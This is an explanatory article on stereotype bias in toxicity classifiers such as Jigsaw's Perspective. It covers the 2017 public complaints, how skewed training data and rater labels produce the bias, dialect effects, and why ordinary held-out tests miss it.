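# Stereotype bias in toxicity classifiers: how it arises, why tests before release miss it, and how user reports and group-by-group testing find it

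## Toxicity classifiers and the complaints about Perspective in 2017

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how rude or abusive a piece of text is. News sites, forums and gaming platforms use such programs because they receive more comments than their staff can read. Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, released the best-known one, Perspective, in February 2017. Within a day, users were publishing harmless sentences that it had given high scores. That August, a librarian in Vermont found that "I am a man" scored 20% toxic and "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%.

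Neither sentence attacks anybody. They differ only in the words that name a group, which researchers call identity terms. A classifier has a stereotype bias when its scores reflect a common association between a group and abuse instead of what the text says. The people most likely to write "I am gay" or "I am deaf" in a harmless comment are gay or deaf themselves, so a tool that Jigsaw built to keep people in discussions can hide what they write.

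### From labelled comments to a score

Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. It paid large numbers of online workers to rate comments by that definition, with ten workers rating each comment. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes one classifier that the Jigsaw team built from such ratings. The team trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The network takes in a comment and outputs a number, and training adjusts the network's internal weights so that the number rises for comments labelled toxic and falls for the others. After enough rounds of training, the network can score comments that no rater has seen.

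The network receives comments and labels but not the definition of toxicity, so any wording that tends to accompany the toxic label can raise a score. *When computers learn to swear*, Google's launch announcement, described the score as a measure of how similar a comment is to comments that people had called toxic. The score runs from 0 to 1, but Perspective's public demo showed it as a percentage, which is easy to misread. A score of 87% does not mean that 87 in 100 readers would take offence, or that the measured probability of harm is 87%.

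Each site decides what to do with the scores. Usually it picks a threshold above which it treats a comment as toxic, and then removes the comment, ranks it lower or sends it to a moderator. The New York Times, whose moderators were reviewing about 11,000 comments a day when Perspective came out, used scores to sort the queue. The gaming platform FACEIT, according to a press release by Jigsaw (2021), used them to issue warnings and bans, which players could appeal to a human moderator. Coral, a commenting system owned by Vox Media, showed writers a warning before they posted, and in a controlled study 40% of them changed their comment in response. That figure is a sign of success only if the warnings were right, because it would also include people who reworded a harmless comment after a mistaken warning.

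A classifier can go wrong in two directions. Take a site that receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic (close to the 9.6% share in the data on which Dixon and colleagues tested their model), and suppose that a certain threshold produces these made-up counts:

| | Flagged as toxic | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |

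The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Of the 125 flagged comments, 45 are harmless, or 36%. Neither error rate measures this share, which is much larger than 5% because harmless comments far outnumber toxic ones. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

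### A biased model and an unfair site

Every toxicity classifier is intentionally biased, because its makers want it to score toxic comments higher than harmless ones. Dixon and colleagues therefore use the term *unintended* bias, which they define for these classifiers as a model performing better on comments that contain some identity terms than on comments that contain others. This definition is based only on a comment's text, so a straight man who writes about gay marriage gets the same score as a gay man who writes the same words. They chose it partly for practical reasons, since people who test comment classifiers seldom know who wrote the comments.

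"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" (2018) distinguishes bias in a model from unfairness, which is the effect on people when the model is used. The same bias can affect people differently depending on that use. Suppose a model scores every comment containing the word "gay" above a threshold, whatever the comment says. If a site deletes everything above the threshold, people who want to use the word will find it hard to discuss any subject in which it naturally comes up. On a second site, moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" then appear first, and people who wrote about something else have to wait. A third site also reviews every comment but publishes in batches, so all the comments appear together and the biased score may not harm the writers at all.

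This thought experiment assumes that moderators judge a comment as they would have without the score, though a moderator who sees 0.87 next to a comment may well read it less kindly. Still, tests on the model can establish that its scores are biased, but anyone investigating a complaint also needs to know the site's threshold and what happens to comments above it to say who suffers from that bias and how.

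### The complaints, from launch to reply

Some false positives were known before the launch. In MIT Technology Review's *If Only AI Could Save Us from Ourselves* (2016), David Auerbach, a writer and former Google engineer, described the trial at the New York Times. Erica Greene, an engineering manager there, told Auerbach that the system often flagged comments on articles about Donald Trump because they quoted him. The Times planned to turn off automatic moderation for such articles. These errors involved quotation rather than groups, although Auerbach also warned that such software could tend to "strike diverse content".

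Jigsaw released Perspective on 23 February 2017. It was testing the tool with the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia, as Nieman Lab reported in *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017), and other publishers could apply for access. Jigsaw also put a text box online where anybody could type a sentence and see its score. Most of the complaints that followed were based on scores from that box.

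Auerbach published the first complaints in MIT Technology Review the day after Perspective's launch. *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) listed toxicity scores of 72% for "Jews are human" and 79% for "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat", but 21% for "The Holocaust never happened". The same day, Quartz's *Alphabet's hate-fighting AI doesn't understand hate yet* (2017) ran a longer list of Auerbach's trials, including "whites and blacks are not inferior to one another" (73%), "some races are inferior to others" (18%) and "garbage truck" (78%). Auerbach drew the general conclusion that the system reacted to words and missed meanings. The examples support this, but they differ from each other in too many ways to isolate the effect of naming a group. Jigsaw told Quartz that the software was still in an "alpha stage", and its product manager CJ Adams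 said that the software was limited to the kinds of abuse in its first training data.

Better evidence began to appear on 12 August, when the programmer Dan Luu posted examples on Twitter of biases that the system had picked up from its data. His thread prompted a blog post from the language-technology project ConceptNet, *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, which compared sentences that differed by one word. "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4%, and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" scored 21%. A suggestion to get Italian food scored 9%, and one to get Mexican food scored 29%. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37%, and "Islam is a major world religion" scored 66%. Because the rest of the sentence stayed the same, the name, cuisine or religion must account for the difference.

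The Perspective team later told the blog's author that the model had no inherent bias against non-white names, and that it gave higher scores to names such as "DeShawn" because of how it handled words outside its vocabulary. The names typical of white Americans were all in the vocabulary. This fault needs a different repair from an inherent bias, but the score for somebody called DeShawn is the same. According to ConceptNet, Jigsaw also changed the demo to label any text below a certain score "not toxic", which made the smaller gaps harder for outsiders to see.

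Later that month Wired published a map of online trolling in the United States. The commenting company Disqus had run Perspective over 92 million comments by almost two million authors, and Vermont ranked as the most toxic state. Jessamyn West, a librarian in rural Vermont and former director of operations at the discussion site MetaFilter, wanted to know what kinds of sentences the software would rate as toxic, so she typed in some that people might use to describe themselves and posted the results on Twitter. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures of AI systems, lists the case as *Incident 13* and records scores of 20% for "I am a man" and 87% for "I am a gay black woman". West also tried sentences about disabilities, including deafness and wheelchair use, and "I am a woman who is deaf" received an especially high toxicity score.

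On 24 August West explained the problem in Vermont Public's *Making Sense Of Data In The News* (2017): "Talking about gay people doesn't necessarily mean you're fighting about gay people." West suggested that perhaps Vermonters were only discussing social justice more than their neighbours in New Hampshire. This is plausible, but the scores from the text box do not establish it. InsideHook reported that the map counted a comment as toxic if it scored 0.9 or higher. "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, so it would not have been counted, but a comment that starts from that score needs little more to reach the threshold. The bias may therefore have inflated the count for some places. Wired declined to release the data, so nobody outside could check.

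In September, Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) brought the complaints to a wider public. Its writer, Violet Blue, repeated West's experiment with other descriptions. "I am a black sex worker" scored 89%, "I am a porn performer" 80% and "I am a black trans woman with HIV" 77%. A political sentence that named no group, "People will die if they kill Obamacare", scored 95%, so identity terms were not the only source of error. A Jigsaw spokesperson replied that Perspective was a work in progress and that "we expect to encounter false positives as the tool's machine learning improves". Motherboard reported much the same answer in *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* (2017).

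The reply was true, since all classifiers produce false positives, but it did not address the complaint that these false positives kept falling on the same groups. On 7 September, Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, quoted a second official statement, that the technology "will naturally improve over time". The article also quoted an unnamed person familiar with Jigsaw, who said that comments containing such phrases very often contained swear words or other offensive language, and that Jigsaw was already adding to its training data to correct for this. On the same day Jigsaw opened a blog, "The False Positive", about the difficulties of building such tools. By July 2018 Google itself was describing the fault. Hutchinson (2018), in *Fairness matters*, wrote that models like Perspective's might mistake positive uses of "gay", "lesbian"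 or "transgender" for negative ones.

All of these trials used sentences made up to test the tool. They show that the scores were biased, but give little evidence of how many real comments any site hid as a result. The following year, *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media*, from the MIT Center for Civic Media, described a case from actual use. The centre ran Gobo, a tool that let people filter their own social media feeds, and Gobo's rudeness filter relied on Perspective. A new member of the team set the filter to "less rude" and saw many posts by women of colour disappear, including friendly ones with no swear words. Several of these were in African American English, so dialect was probably a bigger cause here than identity terms. The team had not noticed the problem before releasing the filter, and responded by adding a warning to the site.

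### Who found the bias

Jigsaw and Google have published several accounts of the discovery, which differ slightly. According to the fullest, in a machine learning course that Google later published for developers, the Jigsaw team first evaluated the model on its test data, where it did well. The team also audited the raters' labels, worried that errors in the training data might still cause bias. But "users still uncovered a false-positive problem for comments containing identity terms". A second audit then led the team to the cause, a training set in which most of the comments with identity terms were toxic.

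In their 2017 paper, Dixon and colleagues, who all worked at Jigsaw, do not mention users. They write that "initial versions" of classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man", but do not say who noticed or when. Lucy Vasserman, one of the paper's five authors, came closer to the course's version in *Conversation—AI*, her slides for a later talk. She wrote that a public demo "has enabled us to find and fix problems", but "us" leaves unclear whether the team or the public found them.

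These statements can all be true at once. The team may have seen odd scores in early versions and thought them minor until outsiders began posting them, or it may have known nothing until then. No account gives a date for the first audit of the labels, so it could have taken place before the launch or between the launch and the complaints of August. Google doesn't identify its "users", who could have been Auerbach, Luu and West, or moderators at one of the partner newspapers who never spoke in public. The starting date is also uncertain, since the AI Incident Database gives 27 February 2017, three days after Auerbach published the first scores.

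The people who complained publicly were "users" only in a loose sense. Auerbach had been a software engineer at Google, Luu was a programmer, and West had years of experience running a large forum. They suspected that the tool might be biased, thought of sentences that would reveal it and typed them in, which was an informal test. Jigsaw's staff could have typed the same sentences before 23 February. None of the three was complaining that a site had taken down their own comment. People whose comments had been removed were less able to complain, since they would not normally have seen a score or known that Perspective played any part in the decision.

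### Reach and closure

Perspective continued to spread despite the complaints. In February 2021, Jigsaw announced that the tool was handling 500 million requests a day and had gained partners including Le Monde and El País. Researchers also studied it and used it to evaluate other systems, including language models; *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 241 papers.

Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no direct help with migration, so each site that still relies on Perspective has to choose a replacement and test it for the same bias.

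## Tracing the stereotype to the training data and its labels

When a classifier gives "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, the most likely source of the error is the labelled comments it was trained on. Dixon and colleagues found the word "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data, but in only 0.5% of all 127,820 comments. This check only requires counting the comments that contain a word, so anyone with a labelled dataset can do it before training a model.

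### Counting identity terms

Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms by hand and looked for such differences. Their percentages show that "gay" is over-represented in toxic comments, but the association that a classifier picks up runs the other way: of the comments that contain "gay", how many are toxic? Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

share of "gay" comments that are toxic = (share of toxic comments with "gay" × share of all comments that are toxic) ÷ share of all comments with "gay"

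The paper gives the share of all comments that are toxic only for the test set, where it is 9.6%. The training set's share is probably close to that, because the test set is a sample of the same Wikipedia comments. Using 9.6%, the estimated share of comments containing "gay" that are toxic is 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 = 0.576, or about 58%, compared with less than 10% of all comments.

The same sum for other terms, with a rough count of the harmless comments that contain each one:

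| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Estimated toxic share | Harmless comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% | 270 |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% | 40 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% | 160 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% | 100 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% | 680 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% | 40 |

These estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded, apparently to one significant digit. The true share for "gay" could be anywhere from about 44% to 75%. For "muslim" it could be anywhere from 25% down to 10%, which would be no higher than the share among all comments. Anyone with the dataset can avoid the problem by counting toxic and harmless comments directly.

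Counts of single words also combine a word's different senses. "Black" looks nearly harmless at 11%, but that figure mixes comments about black people with comments about black holes. Dixon and colleagues name "black" and "white" as words that their method handles poorly for this reason. To find out which sense dominates, someone has to read a sample of the comments behind each count.

### How correct labels teach a false rule

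If the raters labelled every one of these comments correctly, the 58% accurately describes Wikipedia's talk pages, where people used "gay" as an insult and seldom had a reason to mention that they were gay while arguing about an article. Groups that are often attacked will tend to appear mostly as targets in any such collection.

Training on this data teaches the classifier a false rule, that the word "gay" is itself a sign of abuse. Each toxic comment containing the word tends to raise its contribution to the score, and each harmless one tends to lower it. The network can use context to tell an insult from a description, but as Dixon and colleagues explain, with too few examples nothing in the training forces it to. The rule produces few mistakes on this data because only about 270 of the more than 115,000 harmless comments contain the word. It would produce far more on data from a forum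 where gay people talk about their weekends.

Comment length adds to the bias. Toxic comments in the Wikipedia data tend to be short, and the network was sensitive to length. "I am a gay man" resembles the insults in both wording and length, and it has few other words that could lower its score. An overall count of toxic comments containing a word can hide this problem. In a made-up dataset, 1,000 comments contain the word "deaf" and 100 of them are toxic, which is about average. If 80 of the toxic ones are among the 100 shortest, then 80% of the short comments with "deaf" are toxic, and "I am deaf" is also short. The count therefore has to compare comments of similar length, as Dixon and colleagues did when deciding how many harmless examples to add.

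### When the labels themselves are biased

The other possibility is that the raters called harmless comments toxic. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, separates sampling bias, which comes from how researchers collect the texts, from annotation bias, which comes from how people label them. It attributes a classifier's reliance on particular words to both. To tell the two biases apart, an auditor can ask people who know a group's usage to reread the comments labelled toxic that mention the group. If they confirm the labels, the sample is skewed, but if they overturn many of them, adding more data labelled in the same way will not help.

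The best evidence of biased labels concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. It is common among African Americans, though many do not use it and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two sets of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowd workers had labelled for several kinds of abuse. Twitter did not record its users' race, so the researchers used an existing model that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. Tweets with higher estimates were more often labelled "offensive" in the smaller set (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

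Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set and measured its false positives on tweets kept out of training. The classifier trained on the smaller set flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. For the "abusive" label in the larger set, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. These figures treat the raters' labels as correct. If a rater wrongly labeled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier also flagged it, the result counted as correct, so the real gap may be wider.

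To test the labels more directly, Sap and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whether each of 1,351 tweets could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw a note about its author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes" without any added information, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the author's likely race.

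All three groups rated the same tweets, so the text cannot explain the drop. But the workers were not necessarily judging correctly now. The added instructions told them that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some workers may have just followed that suggestion. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues point out that a wish not to seem prejudiced could also have affected their answers. Even so, the result means that a label depends partly on what the rater knows about the writer, and raters for most datasets know nothing about the writer.

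Jigsaw's response did not make clear how far this applied to Perspective. In *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2019), Jigsaw's chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, welcomed the research and said that context "really matters", but did not say where Jigsaw's raters came from or whether it would give them more information about who wrote the comments.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, extended the comparison to five sets of labelled tweets. They trained a simple classifier on each set and applied it to tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and by people who mostly wrote in standard American English. The classifier trained on the smaller set from Sap's study labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive and 6.5% of the second group's. The one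 trained on the larger set labelled 17.8% and 8.0% "abusive". The classifiers flagged the first group's tweets more often in nearly every comparison, and the one clear exception was a label for racist tweets. Nobody had labelled the tweets being compared, so these figures show how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong.

Davidson and colleagues also show that both kinds of bias can occur in a single dataset. The collectors of the smaller set searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Some of these terms are common in African American English, so the search returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect, and raters then labelled many of them offensive. Using expert raters did not remove the problem. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five sets, and the classifier trained on it still flagged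 tweets in African American English as sexist almost twice as often (2.3% against 1.2%).

### Two objections: inferred dialect and profanity

Both studies used the same dialect model, which could have created part of the gap. The model identifies dialect by vocabulary. If it counts a swear word as a sign of African American English, the tweets it assigns to that dialect will contain more swearing because of how the model sorts them. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

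Sap and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the smaller set gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for tweets by white people. The gap therefore remains without the dialect model, but the ratio falls from about 2 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. In a sample of these tweets, the correlation between Perspective's toxicity scores and African American authorship was only 0.042, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 for estimated dialect in the two labelled sets, where abusive language is much more common. An auditor who looks only at datasets built to contain abuse may overestimate how much the bias affects everyday posts.

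Some recent work still has the problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) scored 10,000 tweets in each dialect with toxic-bert, a public classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard English. Ghimire inferred dialect with the same older model and assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so the result is open to both objections. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a better procedure, in which human annotators first state whether they speak the dialect, then judge whether each tweet sounds natural and whether it contains words that only look toxic.

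Profanity is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gaps. Davidson and colleagues repeated their comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word, such as a form of the N-word that many African Americans have reclaimed and use in a friendly or proud sense. Most of the gaps became smaller and a few reversed. The classifier trained on the smaller set now labelled 57.8% of tweets in African American English as hate speech, against 64.5% of tweets in standard English, although it still labelled tweets in African American English as merely "offensive" more often.

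In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) replaced the swear words in about 6,000 African American English tweets with milder words. The share that one classifier called offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%, and the share that another called abusive fell from 67.8% to 51.0%. Four features of the dialect's grammar made little difference. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the direction of the effect, but found that its size depended heavily on the list of replacement words. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 rewritten tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning, so some profanity remained. They also had no comparison group in standard English, so their figures measure how much swearing raises a score but not how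 much of the gap between dialects it explains.

So swearing probably accounts for a good part of the difference. The classifiers may still be biased, depending on what the swearing means. Sap and colleagues report that in December 2018 Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. In African American English, the second sentence is an ordinary way of saying the first. A classifier that reacts to "ass" has mistaken profanity for rudeness or disrespect, and a rater who labels the sentence toxic has made the same mistake. The case against bias is stronger where one group does write more insults, and a study can't rule that out without reliable labels for both dialect and abuse.

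### Who the raters are

Labels may depend on the rater's own background as well as on information about the writer. In a 2021 study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated 20 comments, and five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. All five gave the same rating on only 15% of them. The researchers chose many of the comments because people were likely to disagree on them, so agreement on ordinary comments is probably higher.

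They then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would rate a comment as at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for other raters, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for people who had not. People who called religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of people who called it unimportant. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority had a much smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 1.13.

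Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If other raters called a comment toxic 25% of the time, odds 1.64 times as high would mean that LGBTQ+ raters did so about 35% of the time.

LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call a comment toxic, but the study covered comments in general, not harmless comments that mention gay people specifically. The result therefore does not show that these raters would give "I am a gay man" a higher score, or that hiring more of them would lower that score. It does show that a different pool of raters would produce a different training set, and that a single majority label hides this. Developers who keep every rating, along with some information about who gave it, can at least check whether the groups disagree about comments that mention them.

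Raters' beliefs are more directly connected with bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 study in which Sap's group measured raters' racist beliefs with a questionnaire. Raters who scored higher were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A classifier trained on such raters' labels would tend to flag Black writers wrongly and to miss attacks on them.

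Newer datasets build this comparison into their design. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), 828 people rated posts about eight groups, including Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and half of the 40,000 ratings came from members of the group a post was about. The ratings that Kumar's and Sap's teams collected include many comments that split raters into camps. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reanalyzes those ratings to separate disagreements that follow group lines from those that do not. This matters for an audit because a split between raters is not in itself a sign of bias.

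Replacing human raters with language models does not remove the dialect problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models as raters, and 18 of them rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard English. The average difference in toxicity ratings was small, at 0.091, compared with 0.774 for ratings of how professional the text sounded. But a single model could apply the same small error to every label in a dataset, whereas a group of human raters includes people who disagree with one another.

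### Word vectors and unknown names

A classifier also has to turn words into numbers, and this step can introduce a stereotype of its own. Many systems use word vectors, lists of numbers that a program derives from a very large body of text so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. If news articles in that text mention a group mostly in connection with crime, the vector for the group's name can end up close to those of negative words before anyone has labelled a comment.

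Rob Speer, who wrote the ConceptNet post about names in August 2017, blamed this step for Perspective's scores. A month earlier, Speer had published a "cautionary tutorial" showing that a simple classifier built on popular word vectors would rate some ethnic names and cuisines as negative. In the August post, Speer claimed that Perspective worked in exactly that way. In April 2018, after hearing from the Perspective team, Speer withdrew the claim that the system was built on word2vec, a widely used set of vectors, but maintained that it had learned the same biases.

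Speer's report is the only source for the team's explanation that names such as "DeShawn" were missing from the vocabulary, and Speer does not explain why an unknown word should raise a score. One plausible reason is that many systems replace every unknown word with the same placeholder. Unknown words in online comments include many misspelled and disguised insults, so the placeholder can come to count as a sign of abuse. Speer gives a single score, 21%, for "Shaniqua", "Jamel" and "DeShawn", which fits the placeholder explanation fairly well, although Speer may have grouped scores that were only similar.

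A simple experiment could have shown which explanation was right. If the team's vocabulary explanation was correct, a nonsense word or a rare Norwegian name would have scored about as high as "DeShawn". If the word vectors caused the gap, names from different groups would have scored differently even when all of them were in the vocabulary. The vocabulary explanation also could not account for the gap between "Christianity" and "Islam", unless one of those common words was missing too. A vocabulary that contains the typical names of white Americans but not those of Black Americans is also a skewed sample.

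A similar effect may also explain an odd result for "bisexual" in the Wikipedia data. The word was rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, yet it comes second, after "queer" and ahead of "gay", in Dixon and colleagues' chart of false positive rates, which appears to run from highest to lowest. Counting how often a term appears in toxic comments can therefore miss one that receives biased scores. Only about 40 comments contained "bisexual", too few for the network to learn much about it directly. The network may have treated it like "gay" and "lesbian" because the words occur in similar contexts, or handled it badly because it was so rare.

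### Experiments that separate the causes

Most classifiers now start from a language model already trained on a huge amount of general text, which developers then train further on labelled comments, a step called fine-tuning. The stereotype could come from either stage. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tested this on two tasks, judging the toxicity of Wikipedia talk-page comments and guessing people's occupations from their biographies. The fine-tuning data accounted for most of the variation in bias.

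Changing the counts does not necessarily remove the bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that simple changes to how often terms and labels occurred together had no effect when the model had already been trained on general text. In the 2024 study, such changes made a difference only occasionally, and only in models without that earlier training. The general text seems to supply associations that a modest change in the labelled data cannot undo. Even so, Steed and colleagues thought carefully selecting the fine-tuning data was more promising than trying to clean the underlying language model.

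Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, reached a similar view using about 400,000 of Jigsaw's later comments. The share of toxic comments differed between marginalised groups and others by 7.7 percentage points for religion and 2.7 for gender. They compared these gaps with differences in false positive rates for three language models. The correlation was 0.98 for one model and −0.04 for another, but none of the correlations was statistically significant because each relied on only a few data points. Attempts to remove stereotypes from the language models before fine-tuning mostly failed to make the classifiers fairer. Elsafoury and colleagues had no information about Jigsaw's raters, so they left label bias out of the comparison.

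Published datasets seldom include information about who the raters were. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) partly gets around this. Starting from the larger set of tweets in Sap's study, it compares a training set in which the two dialects have different proportions of hate speech labels with one in which the proportions match. A gap that disappears in the matched set came from the proportions, while one that remains must have another source, such as the individual labels or the language model. If a gap remains, an auditor would need people who know the dialect to relabel some of the tweets.

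## Why an ordinary test before release misses the bias

Developers normally test a classifier before release on a held-out test set, which is labelled text from the same source as the training data that they keep out of training. They compare the model's answers with the labels and report one overall figure, such as the share of correct answers. Perspective's model passed this test, and the result may have been accurate. A model can do well on a held-out set and still give "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87%, because the set has the same skew as the training data and contains very few harmless comments of that kind.

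### The false rule usually gives the right answer

Dixon and colleagues tested their Wikipedia classifier on 31,866 talk-page comments, of which 9.6% were toxic. If "gay" was as common in the test comments as in the training data, about 159 test comments contained it, and about 68 of those were harmless.

A model that cannot tell from context whether "gay" is an insult or a description would be right about the 91 toxic comments if it flagged all 159, but about only the 68 harmless ones if it let them all through. Treating "gay" as a sign of abuse therefore gives the model 23 more correct answers.

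The 68 harmless comments are also too few to affect the overall result much. Suppose the model wrongly flags every one of them, when it would otherwise have let them all through:

| Measure | Comments it covers | Effect of the 68 errors |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate for "gay" | 68 | rises from 0% to 100% |
| Overall false positive rate | about 28,800 | rises by 0.24 points |
| Overall accuracy | 31,866 | falls by 0.21 points |

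Because this calculation uses rounded percentages, the true number of harmless comments with "gay" could be anywhere from about 36 to 99. Even 99 errors would lower accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Dixon and colleagues used a different overall measure, AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even if all 68 harmless comments scored higher than every toxic comment in the set, AUC would fall by no more than 0.0024. Dixon and colleagues saw a bigger drop, from 0.960 to 0.957, when they added 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data as a control. When they instead added harmless passages containing identity terms, the differences between the terms' false positive rates shrank by 29% in total. AUC on the held-out set was 0.959, slightly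 below the original 0.960, so someone comparing the two models by AUC alone would have had no reason to choose the less biased one.

High accuracy is easy to reach. A program that flagged nothing would correctly classify about 90.4% of the Wikipedia test comments. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) reported in *Your fairness may vary* that the equivalent figure for a later Jigsaw dataset was about 92%, so they preferred a measure that gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight.

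A test with better sentences can still miss the bias if it produces only one overall figure. Dixon's team also made a test set of 77,000 examples by putting many identity terms into the same sentence templates. The original model's AUC on these was 0.952, only slightly below its 0.960 on ordinary comments. The bias became clear only when the team calculated a separate false positive rate for each term.

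### Why checking the labels did not help

Jigsaw's first audit of the raters' labels also missed the problem because, according to Google, the labels were correct. An auditor who reads comments one at a time can find a wrong label, but the skew only appears when someone groups the comments by the terms they contain. In a random sample of 1,000 comments from the Wikipedia training data, about five would contain "gay". Three of those might be insults that the raters had correctly labelled toxic, and an auditor would not find that odd.

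In its second audit, the team looked at comments with identity terms and found that most were labeled toxic. The published Wikipedia counts support this for "gay" but not for "muslim" or "black", whose estimated toxic shares are 19% and 11%. Perspective may have had different training data, or the course may have simplified the finding. A classifier can be biased against a term even if most comments containing it are not labeled toxic, so an auditor should compare the term's toxic share with the average rather than with 50%.

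### What an average can hide

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models whose data change after training, includes a larger experiment on this problem, using 450,000 comments on news articles from the Civil Comments platform. Crowd workers labelled each comment for toxicity and marked which groups it mentioned. The researchers picked eight identities and split the comments mentioning each into toxic and harmless, which gave them 16 groups. A standard model classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group.

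The model did worst on groups of *toxic* comments, which it often let through, so the 56.0% reflects a different fault from the one people found in Perspective. For example, the model caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments about religions other than Christianity and Islam. It was also less accurate on toxic comments in general, because they were a minority of its training data, so part of the 36-point gap has nothing to do with identity.

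The researchers also trained a version that was meant to perform about equally well on toxic and harmless comments. Its overall accuracy was 90.2%. It still missed between 20% and 31% of the toxic comments about each group, but its false positive rates varied more from group to group:

| Harmless comments that mention | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Christians | 7.4% |
| women | 10.0% |
| men | 11.6% |
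| Muslims | 19.3% |
| LGBTQ people | 24.0% |
| white people | 26.6% |
| Black people | 27.8% |

The model did almost as badly on comments about white people as on comments about Black people, so any discussion of race may have affected its predictions. The labels could also account for some of the differences, because raters may disagree more about comments on some groups than on others. *WILDS* could not separate the effect of the labels from the model's own errors.

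Overall accuracy gives a developer little incentive to fix the bias. Of the 133,782 comments in the test set, 3,335 are harmless and mention Black people. Cutting the false positive rate for this group from 27.8% to 7.4%, the rate for comments that mention Christians, would prevent about 680 errors and raise overall accuracy by half a percentage point.

Splitting an ordinary test set by group helps only if each group is large enough. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter*, rebuilt a classifier for TikTok videos whose makers had reported 89.37% accuracy but no results by group, and split 790 test clips by language. The classifier flagged 2 of the 12 harmless clips whose language the software could not identify (16.7%) and 4 of the 46 harmless clips in English (8.7%). With only 12 clips in one group, the difference could easily be chance. Dixon's held-out set would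 have had the same problem, with only about ten comments containing "bisexual".

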